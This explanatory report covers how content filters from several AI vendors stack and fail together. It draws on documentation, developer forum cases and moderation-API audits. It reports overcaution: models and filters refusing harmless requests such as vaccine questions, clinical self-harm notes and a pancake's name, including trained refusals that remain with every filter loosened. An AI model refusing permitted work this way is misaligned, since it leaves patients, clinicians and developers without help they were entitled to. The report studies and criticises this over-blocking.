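# How stacked content filters from different vendors interact and fail together

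## What are stacked content filters, and who controls each layer?

A content filter is a program that checks text or images going into or out of an AI model and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Companies that build products on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) often rent a model instead of training one. They rent it from its maker, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or from a cloud host, such as Microsoft's Azure or Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the maker or host usually runs its own filters. If the company behind the product adds another filter, each request or answer must pass all of them in turn. Two or more filters arranged this way are called stacked filters, or a stack.

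The company that supplies or hosts the model runs provider filters, and the company that makes the product can add its own application filters. The user gets an answer only if every filter lets the message through, but the product's company controls only some of them. Harmless and harmful texts about medicine, mental health and sex share much of their vocabulary, so a filter can block a question that the product was built to answer. Most public information about these filters comes from vendors' documentation, which covers each vendor's filter in isolation. Few published measurements cover stacks that combine filters from different vendors.

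### The path of one request

Suppose a person with a spinal cord injury asks a health app, "Which positions are comfortable for sex after a spinal cord injury?" The request is benign because it falls within the app's purpose and does no harm. A typical stack applies five checks to it.

| Layer | Owner | What it checks | What comes back after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application input filter | The company behind the app | The user's question | A message that this company wrote |
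| Provider input filter | The company that supplies or hosts the model | The user's question | An error code |
| Trained refusal | The company that trained the model | The conversation, including the app's instructions | An ordinary sentence declining to help |
| Provider output filter | The company that supplies or hosts the model | The model's answer | An empty or cut-off answer with a marker |
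| Application output filter | The company behind the app | The model's answer | A preset message, or the answer with parts masked |

The app's owner can run the first check before the model does any work. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this arrangement for blocking disallowed requests. The owner may build this filter, call a moderation API (an online service that labels or scores content), or run a guard model (a language model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe). Amazon sells a ready-made version. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when the service blocks a question, it returns a preset message and discards the model's run.

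If the question passes, it reaches the provider's input filter. On Azure, the classifiers for harmful content check the latest user message, according to Microsoft's guide to configuring them. The app's standing instructions to the model may well say that its users are rehabilitation patients, but Microsoft doesn't list those instructions among the text this filter checks. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that a blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. The app's owner has to decide what the user sees instead.

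The next layer is the model itself, which may decline a request because of how its maker trained it, with no separate filter involved. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three signals. When one of Anthropic's classifiers interrupts an answer, the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and normally names a policy category. When a request fails an input check, the app gets a 400 error. When the model itself declines, the app gets standard text like any other answer, so the refusal is hard for software to recognise. A classifier's refusal also arrives as a technically successful response, so an owner who monitors only error rates will miss it.

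Developers can struggle to tell which layer produced a refusal. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained on Microsoft's support forum that an app for booking medical appointments kept returning a polite refusal, although its violence and self-harm filters were already at their loosest setting. One respondent blamed a built-in safety layer that customers cannot configure. A Microsoft moderator suspected that a newer model was more restrictive. Moving the deployment to another Azure region apparently fixed the problem, and the discussion turned to server load. The polite refusal looks more like one the model learned in training than like Azure's documented error for a blocked prompt, but nobody in the thread established which layer had produced it.

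If the model writes an answer, it goes through the provider's output filter. If Azure's filter blocks the answer, the app normally receives no text, only a marker that gives the content filter as the reason. If the app streams the answer, showing it as the model produces it, the user may read several sentences before the text stops. Microsoft also documents that if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered and the response includes an error note, which the app's owner has to check for.

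Last, the application's output filter checks what is left. Amazon's version either replaces a blocked answer with the preset message or masks personal data and lets the rest through. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation API, warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

To the user, blocks from different layers look much the same. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, documentation from a business-software company, includes a sample response whose visible text is "Blocked due to policy violation." A separate field records that Amazon's filter blocked the input for violence and that none of the customer's own filters applied. A developer can look up those details, but the user sees only the message. A benign request that gets no answer is a false refusal, whichever layer caused it.

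### How a text becomes a score and a score becomes a block

Most of these filters are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories. A classifier gives each text a number or grade for every category. For example, OpenAI's moderation model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and a higher score means greater confidence that the content belongs in that category. The filter then compares each score with a threshold and blocks the content if any score is above the threshold for its category.

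In an example from OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags only the first. But the cut-off need not be 0.5. *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35. Developers can set their own thresholds instead of using the ready-made flag, and OpenAI advises them to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that they may have to recalibrate when the underlying model is updated.

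At any threshold, a filter will block some benign requests or answers (false positives) and let some harmful content through (false negatives). For a given classifier, lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more benign content, and raising it does the reverse. In its guidance on safeguards, Google tells developers to look for a balance and to review cases where they may be over-filtering, since that can also do harm. Each further filter in a stack adds its own errors, and the total depends on how much the filters' errors overlap.

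The vendors' scores measure different things. Azure grades severity, meaning how bad the content is, while Amazon grades confidence that the content is harmful at all. Google's filters for the Gemini models also use probability. Its *Safety settings* illustrates the difference: "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, but "The robot slashed me up" describes more severe violence.

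An owner who sets both an AWS filter and an Azure filter to "High" gets the strictest setting on AWS and the most lenient active setting on Azure. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "High" blocks content that the classifier finds harmful with high, medium or low confidence. On Azure, a threshold of "High" blocks only the most severe content. Microsoft's own pages are inconsistent about this. Its table of thresholds labels "Low" the least restrictive setting and "High" the most restrictive, although the behaviour described in the same table is the reverse. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* correctly calls blocking at low, medium and high severity the strictest configuration.

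### Azure's filter in detail

Azure's filter is a useful example because Microsoft documents its categories at length. It sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft explains that the classifier uses a finer scale and can merge neighbouring grades into the values 0, 2, 4 and 6. Content graded "safe" is labelled but always passes.

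According to Microsoft's list of default policies, the threshold is medium in all four categories for both prompts and answers, so the filters block content rated medium or high and let low-rated content through. For certain models from Azure's wider catalogue, Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* gives a default of medium for text models and low, which is stricter, for image models. Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though its fixed protections against harms such as child exploitation always apply. An app that moves from one host to the other can therefore gain or lose a layer without its owner changing any policy.

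Alongside the four graded categories, Azure has binary detectors, which report only whether they found something. Three are on by default. One checks the user's prompt for a jailbreak, an attempt to make the model break its rules. The other two check the answer, one for known text, such as song lyrics, and one for code from public repositories. Several more are off until the customer enables them, including detectors for malicious instructions hidden in documents, for personal information, and for claims that the source material does not support.

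The default filter may allow the question about spinal cord injury but block a useful answer. Under Microsoft's written definitions, sexual terms in educational and medical contexts are "safe" and personal experiences of sexual problems are "low", and the default filter allows both grades. But "mentions of sexual stimulation and masturbation" are "medium", and a useful answer about sex after an injury that changes sensation could easily mention stimulation. This is an inference from the definitions, not a test result, and the classifier could also grade a clinical answer as "safe" because of its medical context.

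Microsoft trained and tested the four classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says they can work in many other languages, but their accuracy may vary, and it leaves the testing to the customer.

### Misreading and policy mismatch

A wrongful block has two possible causes. The classifier may assign the text a grade that the vendor's own definitions do not support. Or it may apply the definitions correctly when they do not fit the application, which is a policy mismatch. The two are easy to confuse because the user gets no answer in either case.

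A filter can block a phrase by mistake or because its policy covers it, and with self-harm the two can be hard to tell apart. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, described a transcription tool for psychologists and psychiatrists. Azure's filter kept blocking phrases that clinicians have to record, including "no self-injury intentions". That phrase reports the absence of a risk, and Microsoft's definitions class medical uses of such terms as safe, so the block looks like a clear mistake. A Microsoft moderator agreed that these were false positives and explained that the system cannot inherently tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. Another blocked phrase, "patient reports past suicidal ideation", is less clear. Microsoft's "medium" level includes personal experiences of self-harm or suicide, so the filter was arguably following its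 policy. This is one developer's account of one filter, so it is good evidence that such blocks happen but doesn't show how often.

Whether it is a mistake to block the question about spinal cord injury as sexual content depends on whose filter blocked it. OpenAI's category covers content meant to arouse and explicitly excludes sex education and wellness, so a flag from its model would be an error. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines sexual content to include text that indicates sexual activity through direct or indirect references to body parts or sex. The question arguably fits that definition, in which case a block would follow the policy as written.

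A misreading calls for a better classifier, or at least a report to the vendor. Microsoft tells customers to contact support about persistent false positives. A more accurate classifier would not fix a mismatch, and might even apply the unsuitable rule more reliably. Fixing it takes a different rule, such as another threshold, a narrower category, or a custom policy, which Microsoft suggests considering for educational, medical and creative content. Changing a threshold can let through too much. For example, if the health app raised its threshold for sexual content in answers to "High", the filter would pass advice that mentions stimulation, but also a good deal of pornography.

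The distinction also affects how to read vendors' accuracy figures. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.95 for the sexual category. This measure summarises how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless content across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. The figure describes how well the model recognises what OpenAI means by sexual content, so it does not show whether that definition suits a rehabilitation clinic's patients.

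### Why companies add layers, and whose filters end up in them

Most reasons for adding another filter arise because a provider writes its own for all of its customers. Some reasons are legal. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the examples of a bank that blocks requests for illegal investment advice and a call centre that removes personal data from its transcripts. Others concern the brand, such as a shop's wish to keep its assistant from using coarse language. A homework app for children needs stricter limits than a general office assistant, and a service in a language outside Microsoft's eight may want a filter tested in that language. Building a filter can take little data. Google describes training a hate-speech classifier on top of a small language model with only 200 examples.

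Few application owners build every layer themselves, so a single application can easily contain filters from several companies. A configuration template from SAP, the German software company, passes each prompt through Microsoft's Content Safety service and Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, before it reaches Anthropic's Claude. Claude also has its own trained refusals, so three companies' rules apply to the request before SAP's customer adds any. Similarly, agentgateway, a program that routes traffic between applications and models, can place Amazon's filter in front of models that run at Google, on Azure or on a company's own machines.

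The host and the maker of a model may also be different companies. A customer can buy Claude through Microsoft and run it on Microsoft's infrastructure, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic still operates the service and Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review.

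## What can an application's owner see and change in the provider's filter?

How much an application's owner can change a provider's filter depends on the provider. Microsoft, Google and Amazon let customers adjust their general filters for hate, sex, violence and similar content. OpenAI and Anthropic run checks for dangerous uses of their models, such as cyberattacks, and set those thresholds themselves. No filter setting removes a refusal that was trained into the model. The evidence comes from providers' documentation, developers' complaints and one academic comparison, and nearly all of it concerns a single provider's filters rather than a stack from different vendors.

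### What owners can adjust

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. A customer that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the customer's access to the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that stop individual requests. In both systems, most of the owner's choices concern what happens before or after a block.

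| Provider | What the customer can change | What stays fixed | Who can get more control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Thresholds in four categories, separately for prompts and answers; on/off switches for the jailbreak and copied-text detectors | A minimum level of filtering in the four categories | "Managed" customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Google | Thresholds in each adjustable category, including "off" | Protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons | Nobody |
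| Amazon | The strength of each filter, including "none" | Any checks that the model's maker runs | The maker decides |
| OpenAI | Whether to send an identifier for each end user, which can confine a penalty to that user | Risk thresholds and penalties | Approved security professionals and biology researchers |
| Anthropic | Whether another Claude model retries a refused request | The classifiers | Approved security professionals |

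Microsoft offers two settings beyond its ordinary thresholds, both of which require approval. One turns a filter off. The other, "Annotate only", labels content but never blocks it, which would suit an owner who already runs a careful application filter. Only managed customers may apply for full control, and Microsoft isn't accepting new managed customers. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* already carried the same notice in November 2024.

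This can be a serious obstacle for a small company. In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Bell (2026) wrote on behalf of a start-up that handles sensitive material and had spent a year building its product. The team had loosened its filters to block only high-severity content, but one prompt still failed, even after the team cut everything that might look suspicious. Microsoft refused the start-up's request for an exemption, giving "Unmanaged" as the reason.

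Amazon also has a report-only mode, which AWS documents as an ordinary setting with no mention of approval. Google's equivalent is BLOCK_NONE. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* recommends it for apps that have their own moderation, but *Safety and content filters* describes it as a restricted setting that isn't available to all users. Google's default, "Off", returns no scores, so an owner who never changes it can't see how close a message came to being blocked.

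Loosening every adjustable filter still leaves other layers in place. A reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, a thread on Google's developer forum, warns that internal filters can block even mild phrases when every threshold is at its loosest, a broader claim than Google's documented list of severe harms. On Amazon's platform, the remaining layer may belong to a different company. A sample response that AWS published for Claude attributes the block to Anthropic's Usage Policy, and changing Amazon's settings would not lift it.

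Settings can also behave differently from their description. Rehman (2025), in *Default Content Filters Blocking Legitimate Personal Data in Real-Time GPT Bots*, complained that Azure's filters were interfering with phone numbers. A Microsoft moderator replied that the default filter still applies underneath a customer's own. According to Microsoft's guide, however, customers attaching a new filter are asked to confirm that it will replace the model's existing one. The guide also lists the personal-information detector as off by default, so the reply didn't explain why phone numbers caused trouble. The same month, Klymok found that a custom filter worked in Azure's test window but not when an agent (a program in which the model can use tools) called the same model. Owners therefore have to test the finished application as well as check the configuration page.

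### Who can get an exemption

Anthropic's and OpenAI's exemptions are for specialists. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals access to models with less restrictive classifiers. Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days. It considers what the applicant does, whether it can verify their identity, and whom the work will ultimately serve. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it can narrow or withdraw an exemption later.

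A company with this access can use it on its own code. With separate approval, its staff can also use the model to do security work for customers. But Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. Similarly, organisations with managed workspaces in OpenAI's Trusted Access programme cannot extend their access to customers or third parties. Individuals can have trouble getting access. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a biology researcher complained that the restrictions affected half of their work and that they could not apply as an individual.

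These programmes would not help a typical health app much. They cover cybersecurity and, at OpenAI, biological research, while a health app is more likely to have trouble with questions about sex, self-harm or medicines. Its users are also members of the public, whom neither company has verified. Microsoft's exemption covers the sexual and self-harm filters, but new customers can't get it.

### What a block reveals

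Amazon gives developers some of the most useful information about a block. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* shows a record with the category, the classifier's confidence and the filter's strength. A developer might learn from this that the classifier flagged the text as violent with only low confidence, and that a lower strength would let it through. The developer can use the report-only mode to check this before any user encounters a block.

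How much detail Google gives about a block depends on the interface. On Google Cloud, the record of a blocked answer can include probability and severity scores for every category and mark the category that triggered the block. For a blocked prompt, the only reason given may be "OTHER" or unspecified. In Google's example for a newer interface, the error has the code "safety" and mentions "harmful content" but doesn't name a category.

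Anthropic's classifiers normally report one of five policy areas. Four are specific, such as "cyber" and "bio", and "general_harms" covers the rest of its usage policy. A wrongly blocked question about sex or medication would most likely get that last label, and the owner would learn very little from it. Sometimes the category is empty, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent. Anthropic charges owners for refusals in three categories, even if they arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It says it measures few false positives in these categories.

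OpenAI may block an end user's identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, a restriction it currently applies to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. It says that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Owners who think that a benign request keeps failing can contact support, but OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID, which are hard to supply if the owner didn't log them.

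### The vaccine voicebot

In May 2026, a developer reported a content-filter block in a voicebot that answers patients' questions about vaccination (Rota, 2026, *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*). The bot draws only on government and public-health documents, and its instructions tell the model to stay factual, avoid debating misinformation and refer people to healthcare professionals.

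The bot answered "Are vaccines safe?", "Do they contain poisons?" and "Do they cause harmful side effects?" but failed on "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" and "So this vaccine doesn't cause autism?" For the last two, Azure returned an HTTP 400 error before the model wrote anything, and the bot switched to its fallback routine. Rota reproduced the problem in several healthcare bots. The filter was stopping patients from checking false claims they had heard, which is a large part of what such a service is for.

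The error in Rota's post contains the code "content_filter" and the status 400, but no category. Azure can return more, so Rota may have shortened the error, or other software may have dropped the rest. Without the category, it's impossible to tell whether the classifier flagged the question for hate, self-harm or something else, or whether a looser threshold would have helped.

Rota asked whether Microsoft's policy was meant to work this way and whether a health service could adjust it. A Microsoft moderator answered that filters sometimes block safe requests and that content filtering cannot be fully turned off. The answer cited Anthropic's support site, although it was explaining Azure's filter. Six days later, a volunteer moderator suggested that the filter treats some phrases about vaccines as medical misinformation regardless of the app's instructions, and assumed that looser thresholds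 would not fully disable this protection.

Both answers conflict with Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft lets approved customers turn the filters off, but most customers can't apply for approval, so the first answer is close to the truth for them. Microsoft does not list medical misinformation among its four harm categories or its optional detectors. The second answer may describe an undocumented layer, but the volunteer offered no evidence for one. Rota had still not received a confirmed explanation.

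### Clinical notes, a gas detector and a pancake

Other developers have described similar failures. Their reports, like Rota's, can't show how common the problem is, because people post on support forums when something has gone wrong.

About three weeks after Rota's post, dw-eastwind (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, reported a block in a system that prepares quotations for industrial equipment. A user had asked for a detection tube, which measures low concentrations of gas in workplaces. This error was more informative than Rota's, showing that Azure had rated every category safe except one concerning physical harm, which it rated medium severity. The developer suspected that the filter had reacted to a chemical term in the product's name. Because Azure reported the severity, the owner can see that raising that category's threshold to "High", as any customer can, should let the query pass.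 Other medium-severity content in the same category would then pass too.

The transcription tool for psychologists and psychiatrists had no such easy option. Müller had loosened the other filters as far as Azure allowed and requested an exemption for self-harm. Support staff said they had forwarded the request, but Müller saw no change. A Microsoft moderator then wrote that Microsoft doesn't support fully removing self-harm protections from general-purpose services but allows narrow exceptions in controlled clinical settings. Microsoft typically looks for safeguards such as verified clinician logins, audit logs and documented patient consent. Müller's users were already authenticated clinicians whose patients had consented, so the tool seems to have met at least some of these conditions.

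Another developer, Yoshioka (2025), reported in *Azure OpenAI* that even with the configurable filters off, GPT-4.1 refused a prompt consisting only of the Japanese word for dorayaki, a pancake filled with bean paste. A Microsoft moderator said that the cause was probably the model's own refusal behaviour, which is independent of the customer's filter settings. The polite wording of the refusal supports that explanation. But the response also had the status "incomplete", which would be strange if the model had finished writing a refusal, so another layer may have interrupted the answer.

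### Why it is hard to tell which layer refused

Users can rarely tell a filter's block from a model's trained refusal, because many applications show the same apology for every error and voicebot users see no error code. If an answer is cut off at the end of a sentence, users may not notice that anything failed.

Developers have more information, but the labels can mislead them. In its guide to streaming refusals, Anthropic describes the model's own refusals as ordinary text. But in a billing guide for one of its models, it writes that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both arrive with the stop reason "refusal". Software based on the billing guide would miss any refusal that arrived as ordinary text.

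Software between the provider and the application can also change the label. A testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records Claude's refusals as "content_filter", the same term Azure uses for blocks by its own filter. A developer who sees only the converted label can't tell which company's filter was responsible.

The text that triggers a block may not come from the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A document that the app retrieved to answer a patient's harmless question could therefore trigger a block. The developer would then have to inspect the whole request, not just the question.

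Some blocks are easy to miss because the user still gets an answer. If an owner turns on Anthropic's fallback feature, another Claude model answers when a classifier stops the first one. For about an hour, later messages in the conversation may go straight to the second model. Those responses lack the usual refusal marker because no model refused those messages, so the owner has to check the usage data to see that the model changed. A count of failed requests therefore understates how often the classifier intervenes.

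Trained refusals are also becoming less obvious. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow, an approach called "safe completions", rather than mainly to comply or refuse. OpenAI found that this improved both safety and helpfulness. Its answers may leave something out without an apology or any other sign that software could detect.

### The same provider through two interfaces

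A provider's own chatbot may have different instructions or filters from its API, the interface that applications use, so typing a refused question into the chatbot may not show a developer why the application's request was refused. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and the website for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 by sending 100 sensitive statements to each model through both, which gave 400 responses. The statements covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other topics such as violence and drugs. The team collected all the responses during one week in October 2025, from the same location and with the same introductory instruction.

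Two of the researchers then jointly judged which response in each pair was more "moderated", meaning more restricted or filtered. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, separately judged the same pairs. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs each judge found one interface's response stricter. In the remaining pairs, the judge saw equal moderation or none.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
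|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges found the websites stricter more often than the APIs, but they disagreed greatly about the size of the difference. The human researchers saw a gap of two statements for each provider, which could easily be chance. Claude agreed with them on 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A trained classifier also labelled each response separately. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website responses as moderated, compared with 26% of its API responses. For Gemini, the API rate was higher, at 89% compared with 78% for the website.

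Lipphardt and colleagues' data show that the website and API sometimes respond differently. The data don't support their broader conclusions that websites are consistently more restrictive and that people without technical skills or money get less access to information. Many of the statements were hostile or asked for help with violence, and the study had no harmless statements for comparison, so it doesn't measure false refusals. The team also couldn't see whether a filter, the model's training or the website's hidden instructions caused a difference. Response length varied too, with Gemini's API answers 34% longer than its website answers and ChatGPT's website answers about twice as long as its API answers. Developers can't assume that a question that succeeds on the website will also succeed in an application.

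### Whether providers announce changes

Even a well-tested application can start to fail if the provider changes a filter. Google makes the clearest promise about such changes. It does not update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, although a later version may have a different one. The promise covers only the adjustable filter.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) announced a new "Standard" tier with stronger detection and wider language support. Anthropic disclosed that it updated its biology classifier in its own apps and API on August 6, 2026. The update was to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms later, so in the meantime the same model could block different questions depending on where a customer had bought access. OpenAI warns that its enforcement criteria may change in response to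 real-world use or new models.

Microsoft's defaults have also changed. In November 2024, its guide described the detectors for jailbreaks and copied material as off by default. By February 2025, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* described them as on. An owner who relied on the default and didn't reread the guide could have gained new filters without noticing.

Pan, in *Your Provider's Safety Filter Is Product Policy You Can't Edit*, argues that a provider's filter updates amount to changes in the customer's product. Pan imagines a medical tool whose refusal rate rises from 3% to 11% after a provider tightens a filter for consumers. If a manager at the tool's own company had done this overnight, colleagues would have reversed it. The numbers are invented, but Pan is right about who has authority, since the provider makes the decision even though the owner hears the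 complaints.

### Why providers keep filters closed

The best argument for closed filters is the risk of misuse. Anthropic says its most capable public models could help people carry out large cyberattacks or make biological weapons, so it intentionally made their filters broad. A provider also can't easily check who uses a customer's app. If it relaxed a filter for a company whose product was open to everyone, an attacker could sign up for the product, which is a good reason to limit exemptions to verified staff. Keeping the exact triggers secret also has some value, because detailed feedback would help an attacker find the filter's gaps.

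This argument is much weaker for ordinary health questions. An attacker gains little from learning which of Azure's four categories blocked a question about vaccines and autism. Amazon and Google already return categories and scores for general content, and Azure did so for the gas detector. If these companies can safely reveal that much, preventing misuse doesn't justify leaving an owner to guess why the filter blocked a question.

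Providers also cite the law. The moderator who answered Müller gave safety, regulatory and legal requirements as reasons for keeping the self-harm protections, but named no particular law. Legal duties can clearly justify some fixed filters, such as those for child sexual abuse material, but they are a less convincing reason to block clinical notes. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off its self-harm filter, so it evidently doesn't think the law requires the filter in every case. The law might still require Microsoft to check who is asking, which would justify an approval process but not closing that process to new customers.

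Another concern is that owners would switch every filter off. They have some incentive to, because a false refusal can lose them a customer while the harm from a missed block may fall on someone else. Yet Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default because it considers the model already safe enough for most uses, and Amazon lets customers set each filter to "none". Google's example shows that a major provider can give owners this choice without removing every safeguard. It doesn't prove that Microsoft could do the same without any downside, since Google keeps its fixed protections and its models can still refuse.

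Pan points out that a question about a lethal dose may be a warning sign from a member of the public but routine from a doctor, and that the filter can't distinguish between them. The application's owner often knows who is asking, but the provider has no simple way to confirm what an owner says about its users. The provider can also see patterns of abuse across many customers that a single owner can't. These are reasons for providers to keep control of the most dangerous subjects, but they could still tell owners which category blocked a request and warn them before a filter changes.

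## What do audits of moderation APIs show about single filters?

Researchers outside a company can measure a closed filter's errors by sending it texts that people have labelled and counting its mistakes. Several academic teams have done this with commercial moderation APIs, mostly to study hate speech. They found that filters often flag harmless text because it mentions a minority, and often miss hatred that contains no slurs. Error rates differ widely between vendors, and the results on disability are mixed. The teams tested filters alone or side by side, but none tested a stack of filters from different vendors.

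### How an outsider audits a closed filter

An auditor takes sentences that people have labelled hateful or harmless, sends each one to the filter, and compares the response with the label. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sentences that the filter flags, and the false negative rate is the share of hateful ones that it passes. Comparing these rates across the groups that the sentences are about can reveal over-blocking. For example, a filter that flagged 5% of all harmless sentences but 30% of those about Muslims would be over-blocking speech about Muslims.

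Both rates depend on the threshold. To compare filters without choosing a threshold, auditors use ROC AUC, the probability that a filter gives a random hateful sentence a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect filter gets 100%, and guessing gets 50%.

Auditors compare sentences that are identical except for the group they mention, so that differences in tone or subject can't explain a gap in scores. In an example from *Lost in Moderation* by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), five commercial filters gave "Being Muslim is fun" an average score of 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" an average of 0.36. In some pairs the majority group scores higher, as with "Being White is fun", which averaged 0.33, and "Being Asian is fun", which averaged 0.21. A gap changes the moderation decision only if one sentence scores above the filter's threshold and the other scores below it.

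Auditors can also use a technique called SHAP to estimate how much each word in a sentence contributes to its score. They hide words in different combinations and measure how the score changes. This takes so many queries that, for two of the five filters, it required two weeks of continuous requests.

### Five commercial filters on the same sentences

Hartmann and colleagues used all of these methods. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, a widely used service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The test sentences came from four existing datasets. Civil Comments contains long online comments, and HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hate. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation instead of slurs. SBIC consists of real social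 media posts, and ToxiGen is largely machine-written.

The table gives each filter's false positive rate, followed by its false negative rate.

| Filter | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
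| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% (doubtful) |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

Google's filter had the highest false positive rate on every dataset. On Civil Comments, it missed almost no hate but flagged more than half of the harmless comments. On ToxiGen, Perspective flagged almost nothing harmless but missed three quarters of the hate. Each filter's error rates vary by dataset, so an application's owner can't look up a single figure. Amazon's false positive rate, for example, was 7.5% on one dataset and 44.2% on another.

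Some of the best results may come from filters that were trained on the test data. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer audited four of these services in *Watching the Watchers* (2024) and suspected that Amazon had trained its filter on the Civil Comments dataset, because the filter did so well on it. Jigsaw, which published that dataset, also makes Perspective and reports AUC scores of 97% to 99% for it. Hartmann and colleagues measured Perspective's AUC at 97.2% on Civil Comments but only 70.2% on HateXplain.

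Google's filter again flagged about 41% of harmless sentences on MegaSpeech, a fifth dataset in the earlier audit. Hartmann and colleagues found Google's result so puzzling that they did not entirely rule out a mistake of their own, although the result persisted when they changed which of Google's categories they counted.

The printed figures for OpenAI's filter on ToxiGen can't be right. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the filter classified 70.3% of the sentences correctly, and half of the sentences were hateful. The printed error rates of 5.6% and 33.2% would mean about 81% were correct, while the 2024 paper's rates of 33.2% and 56.0% would mean about 55%. Rates of 3.3% and 56% would fit, so a decimal point may be misplaced. If so, the filter missed more than half of ToxiGen's hateful sentences, not a third.

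### Results for particular groups

The differences between vendors are especially large for some minorities. The audit's sample from ToxiGen includes 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and Google's filter flagged 385. The filter's false positive rate reached 99% for some groups, and Hartmann and colleagues report that sentences about Jewish and disabled people were the worst affected.

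For disability, AUC scores varied widely by vendor. Google's filter scored 45% on Civil Comments and 41% on ToxiGen, which is worse than guessing. Microsoft's scored 67% and 68%. The other three did much better: Amazon's scored 96% and 80%, Perspective 95% and 82%, and OpenAI's 83% and 93%. Checking which API a product uses is therefore more informative than knowing that moderation APIs in general are biased against disabled people. For most of the services, the more common error with disability was failing to flag hate.

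The sentence pairs are the cleanest test of bias, but they provide almost no evidence about disability. Hartmann and colleagues built them from 34 words for minorities and their majority counterparts, such as "disabled" and "abled". None of the more than 25,000 artificial pairs contained a disability word, and only 31 of the pairs from real posts did. The team rightly draws no conclusion from so few.

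The pairs show a consistent bias against LGBTQ people. Replacing a majority term with "gay" raised the average score by 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the umbrella label. Scores range from 0 to 1, so an increase of 0.24 could easily push a harmless sentence over a threshold. OpenAI's filter showed the least bias overall. Amazon's showed the most, mainly in harmless sentences about Muslims and Jews.

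### Identity words, counter-speech and polite hatred

The word analysis suggests that filters make these mistakes because they learn to treat identity words, which are common in abusive posts, as signs of abuse. The words "gay", "muslim" and "chinese" were among those that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. For Google's filter, 26 of the 50 most influential words named an identity.

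Other words matter more for a health app. "Breast" was among the five word groups that contributed most to Microsoft's false positives on ToxiGen. "Health" lowered OpenAI's scores and helped hateful sentences get through. Medical vocabulary may therefore make a filter stricter or more lenient, depending on the word and the vendor.

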